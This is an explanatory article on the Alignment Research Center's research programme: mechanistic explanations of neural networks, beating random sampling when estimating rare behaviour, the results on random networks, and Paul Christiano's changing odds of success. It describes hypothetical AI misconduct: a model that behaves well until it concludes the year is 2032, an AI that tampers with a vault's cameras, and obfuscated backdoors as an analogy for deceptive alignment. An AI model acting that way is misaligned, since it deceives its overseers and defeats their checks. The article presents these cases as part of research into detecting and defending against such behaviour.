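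Even if ARC's conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states a separate version in which explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it. One reader of *Returning to ARC* called the plan a bet on P = NP, the claim that any solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. ARC needs something weaker, because it only has to explain what training finds and can use about as much computation as training does. Christiano said that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that didn't scale as well as training.

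### Obama, apples and the value of a queen

The same former researcher thought ARC was most likely to fail on facts that have no explanation inside the network. If you type "Barack" into a language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason involves American history, which the weights can't supply. For ARC's purposes, the pairing is an empirical regularity, simply true of the training data.

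But once you allow some facts to go unexplained, you need to say which ones. If "this model behaves nicely when asked to" also counts as a brute fact about the data, the explanation is useless for detecting deception.

In 2025, ARC planned to use a scoring rule that rewarded an explanation for covering important things, instead of drawing a line. The search for an explanation would be limited to a share of the compute used in training. The former researcher thought that nobody knew how to make such a search use its compute on scheming rather than trivia, a problem known as capacity allocation.

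Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search that favored such explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached the model's plans. You could restrict the search to what the model itself understands, but "understands" is hard to define for a tiny network that picks the second-largest number from a list.

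Explanations that appeal to goals raise a similar problem. You expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, even if you don't know how they do it. But if ARC explains why a vault's cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making them show one, that explanation fits an AI that protects the diamond and an AI that tampers with the cameras equally well.

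A defender of ARC's approach replied that gradient descent already solves the allocation problem when it trains the network. The network memorizes "Obama" and learns a general rule for falling fruit without anyone specifying which to do, so a well-designed search for explanations could do the same. The former researcher wasn't convinced, because a network learns whatever improves its performance, but the explanation has to cover scheming even when scheming doesn't improve performance.

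Christiano gave a different answer in 2026, after returning to ARC. He said that ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was worrying, because you might then treat the model's honesty as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. Given the rules of chess and the weights of both players, it should be possible to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing many games.

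On this view, brute facts come only from the data, and ARC prefers simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "this particular model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a brute fact. The model's good behavior therefore has to follow from its weights and simpler facts about the data.

Another reason ARC gives for treating the model and the data differently is that gradient descent has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature that way. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the data from samples, but not about the model.

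Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs to allocate capacity among the model's behaviors. It would look for one explanation of everything the model has learned, with roughly as many numbers as the model, and leave the unstructured details to the estimator. In an example from ARC, a circuit has 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output. By chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 ways to set those ten bits. The explanation only has to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. The estimator can then run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer, whereas random sampling would take about 10,000 samples to show that the share isn't 50%.

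This improves on the 2025 plan. It separates the data from the computation, instead of important facts from unimportant ones, and ARC can't blame an empirical regularity if it fails to explain a chess program. But ARC now has to capture all of a model's learned structure, and Christiano agrees that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

Part of the allocation problem also remains, because ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano would like them to be roughly the facts that the model has learned. That might resolve the case of the apples and the Moon, but he says this part has had less attention and that combining it with the rest still raises conceptual problems. Winer wrote for ARC in 2026 that it didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple cases would be a huge red flag.

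### When the finished program hides its workings

Cryptography gives a reason to think some explanations exist but are impossible to find in practice. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but its code doesn't reveal how. More exactly, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their scrambled versions.

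Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* to show that detection can fail. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change what a program does on a single input and hide the change so well that no efficient test for it does noticeably better than guessing, even if the defender is given that input.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. But a trained network could be scrambled in a looser sense, and most networks are already nearly unreadable. If a network is scrambled in this way, a search that starts from its finished weights might fail no matter how good ARC's definition of an explanation is.

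ARC proposes following the network throughout training. Multiplying two large primes is easy, and recovering them from the product is very hard, but anyone who watched the multiplication already knows the primes. Similarly, the attacker who hides a change in a program uses a secret key, and a defender with the key could easily detect the change. ARC hopes that a record of training would serve as the key. The search could then add each piece of structure to the explanation as it formed, instead of recovering it from the finished weights.

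One of ARC's ideas about what to record comes from AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, can reproduce all of its weights. In a sense that program is a complete explanation, but using it means repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer describes these thoughts as half-baked.

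The secret key analogy shows that watching training can help, but not that it would be enough. A key is a short string that someone chose and wrote down, whereas a training run produces an enormous number of tiny weight changes. ARC would still need a method for recognizing the structure in them.

Relying on the training record also has a practical drawback. Companies often build new systems by further training a model they already have. If ARC's method was ready only after the original model had been trained, the former researcher thought the plan might fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

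## What has been achieved since 2023, and how have Christiano's odds changed?

In October 2023, Christiano told Patel that ARC had four full-time staff, had put about three person-years into its work on explanations, and did "not have beautiful results" yet. Earlier that year ARC had offered a prize for solving one of its open problems, and nobody had won it. Christiano thought a PhD student who spent two years on the subject had a good chance of proving nothing.

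When Patel asked for his odds of success, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of finding explanations that accurately reflect reality and work in every application ARC had in mind (the automatic transcript runs the numbers together as "1020 percent"). He thought useful or instructive partial results were more likely. If the project failed, he expected it to be because what ARC wanted from an explanation was "either incoherent or intractably difficult".

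Three person-years isn't much work on a hard problem. Christiano pointed out that someone with a new approach can sometimes solve in three to six months what a team has failed to solve in three years. So the lack of results in 2023 was only weak evidence against the project. ARC's lack of a benchmark was a bigger difficulty, because it couldn't tell whether a method was good enough or how much work remained.

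### A target that ARC could measure

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behavior better than sampling can. This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a program checks each of a model's outputs and flags the catastrophic ones. Developers could look for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely, and train the model to avoid catastrophes on those inputs. But they would need to know the probability of catastrophe for each kind of input. If that probability is one in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly include no catastrophe.

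Such small probabilities are worth estimating because a failure that is rare in testing can become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Developers may be unable to write a fake newspaper article from 2032 that fools the model, but they could write a template and fill in the president's name and other details at random, so that some rare combination would be convincing. A good estimator could detect the danger without anyone finding that combination.

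ARC illustrates how knowing a network's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by watching for catastrophes would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

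ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M(x) be the number that a network outputs on a random input x. If you average the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 samples, for example, ε is 0.01. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, its variance is 1/4 and the typical error is 0.005. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation of about the same length as the weights or shorter, such that for any ε the estimator

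- runs in time of order (1/ε²) × the time of one run of the network,
- has a squared error of at most ε² × the variance of the output, and
- is mechanistic.

Sampling meets the first two conditions, so only the third, that the estimator be "mechanistic", rules it out, and ARC has no formal definition of that word. Its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that the cases it hasn't checked are like the ones it has. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no explanation for the 1s that would apply to other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, but the estimator can't answer 1 until it receives that explanation.

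In 2025 ARC suggested a rough test, which was that a mechanistic method uses no random sampling. Winer's 2026 account for ARC is more permissive, since an estimator may randomly choose which cases to check, provided it doesn't generalize from them. Hilton says ARC can confidently classify most methods but can't yet give a definition that would let outsiders do the same. Until it can, nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole, although anyone can test whether a particular method beats sampling.

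The statement above also has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, which it calls the context. The estimator must estimate the average of M(c, x) over x for a randomly chosen c, and ARC averages its squared error over all contexts. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ questions, far too many for an explanation to list the answers, so the explanation has to contain something about how the network works.

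ARC asks only that a mechanistic estimator match random sampling, because some networks have no structure to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check 512 of them, a mechanistic estimator will do only slightly better than 512 random samples. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on them, though the principle doesn't guarantee this.

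It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the explanation, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a string of random bits into a network's weights. ARC conjectures that every training algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm, which takes the same random bits and produces an explanation in about the same amount of time. The estimator must then match sampling on average over the random bits and the contexts. In practice, the explaining algorithm would run alongside training and roughly double the total computation. This version makes Christiano's hope that explaining a network is no harder than training it more precise, but it doesn't add evidence for it.

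The new target also changed how ARC defines an explanation. According to Hilton, ARC had been listing formal properties that an explanation should have, but found it confusing to say why each was necessary. ARC now defines an explanation as whatever allows an estimator to make good estimates.

### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC's main result so far is about untrained networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which each unit takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and, in their main experiments, outputs max(0, z). The task was to estimate the average output of a particular network over random inputs.

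Their method, cumulant propagation, describes each layer by statistics called cumulants, without running the network. The first-order cumulants are the units' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a normal (bell-shaped) one, for which they are all zero.

The inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A weighted sum of them is also normal, with mean 0 and a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. Replacing the negative values with 0 raises the mean to about 0.4 times the standard deviation. The means and covariances of the next layer's weighted sums follow from those of the first layer's outputs. But these sums are no longer exactly normal, so the algorithm also tracks higher-order cumulants, up to order K. It repeats this layer by layer, and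 the means at the last layer are its estimate.

This works well in a wide network because each unit adds up many small contributions, which makes the departures from normality small. With n units per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Christiano and his coauthors had proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but a straightforward version has an error that doesn't shrink with width, because cumulants that involve the same unit more than once stay large. The new algorithm handles these separately. ARC says that deciding to compete with sampling led it to discover such details.

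For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude max(0, z), and applies only when the required squared error is at most of order 1/n². It also ignores constant factors, which could cancel the advantage at realistic sizes.

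The experiments used the activation function max(0, z) and networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a factor of 1,000. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

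The rare-event test is closer to what ARC wants for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would use. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm still had a relative error under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

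This shows that a method can estimate the probability of an event without any observed examples of it. But a single number exceeding 3 is a much simpler event than a catastrophe, and these networks had not been trained to hide it.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

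The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its algorithms are often slower than sampling in clock time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for real hardware. That is probably fixable, but depth is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If K is 3, going from four layers to 32 with n fixed makes this bound 512 times larger.

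ARC has asked outsiders for help with this through a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC called even the random-network step incomplete and said it was very confident that its methods could be significantly improved. The contest opened in May 2026 with eight-layer networks, each 256 units wide. Phase 1, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), kept that width but increased the depth to 32 layers and the total prize money to more than $150,000. Each entry has a computing budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network.

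Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and may get help from AI. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to use no sampling, so a winning entry that relied on sampling would be some evidence against its approach, at least for networks of this depth. The final ranking is based on networks that the entrants have not seen, and AIcrowd scheduled the results for October 1, 2026.

### The gap between random and trained networks

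ARC compares its random-network result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if ARC could also show how to update an estimate after each step of training, it could carry the estimate through to the fully trained network. ARC expects the updating to be much harder than the base case.

In a random network, the low-order cumulants matter most. Training can make particular high-order ones important, and there are far too many of those to track them all. Even a layer of 256 units has about 183 million different fourth-order cumulants. An explanation of a trained network would have to identify the ones that matter. ARC has suggested describing the trained weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, but doesn't think the idea works quite as stated.

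In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on a very limited case, a network with one extremely wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained. The explanation consists of tables of numbers that ARC thinks it can learn during training. Getting an estimate from these tables requires summing an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate sizes.

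Hilton's experiments on small language models, with one to four layers, gave a less favorable result. His team chose output tokens that the model would rank first with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and tried to estimate that probability from about 100,000 runs. The best of their methods based on the model's internals split the final activations into two parts and combined parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turned n samples into n² combinations. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which samples inputs likely to produce the rare token more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

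The comparison shows that beating naive sampling isn't enough, but not how well a full explanation would do, because the internal method used only the model's last layer. Hilton said that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require ARC to beat every sampling method, and that ARC hadn't shown it could do this for realistic language models.

ARC also has a collection of very small trained networks called AlgZoo. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said explaining them would be "a huge milestone", and that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He didn't think existing interpretability methods could either. One AlgZoo network, with 432 parameters, is trained to pick out the second-largest number in a list of ten and is right about 95.3% of the time. The challenge is to estimate that accuracy from the weights.

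A reader replied to Christiano that they had done so, with a result that matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Even with a billion samples, random error would usually make the sampled figure wrong by several millionths, so such a close match suggests both figures came from the same test inputs. If so, the reader may have described the network's errors correctly, but hasn't made a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

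Since 2023, the Alignment Research Center has gone from having no striking results to beating sampling on wide random networks, but it still can't explain a trained network with a few hundred weights. As of mid-November 2026, the newest post on its blog was Winer's from June.

### From 10–20% to about 10%

Christiano later left ARC and headed AI safety work in the US government. In 2026 he returned as ARC's executive director and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In *Returning to ARC*, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

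He defined those goals more precisely than he had in 2023. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods would also have to work on models trained on real-world data, by separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes. The explanations would have to give estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including for questions that sampling can't answer.

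The two figures estimate the chances of different outcomes, so they don't show a simple loss of confidence. The 2023 figure had no deadline and required explanations to work for all the uses ARC then had in mind, including anomaly detection, which ARC has since mostly set aside. The 2026 figure covers a different list of goals and counts success only if it comes in time.

The deadline matters a lot because Christiano now expects very powerful AI much sooner. In 2023 he put the chance of it at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. When Patel interviewed him again in November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If, for illustration, ARC had no chance of success in that third of cases, an overall 10% chance of success would mean a 15% chance in the other two-thirds, which is the middle of his 2023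 range.

Faster AI progress could also help ARC. Christiano wrote that language models can increasingly automate its technical work, and he was hiring someone to lead that effort. The matching sampling principle makes this easier, because an AI system can try to reduce an algorithm's measured error without anyone having to judge whether the algorithm has "understood" a network. It is uncertain whether this help would come early enough. In September, Christiano thought that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

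Christiano presents ARC's plan mainly as a backup. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and thought very few other projects offered as much. According to Patel's summary of the November interview, Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

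Christiano also expects to learn sooner whether the project is failing. In 2023 he thought ARC would be working on the project for years even in the best case. In 2026 he wrote that ARC was making a specific bet that could be proved wrong, and that if it was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within 6–12 months.
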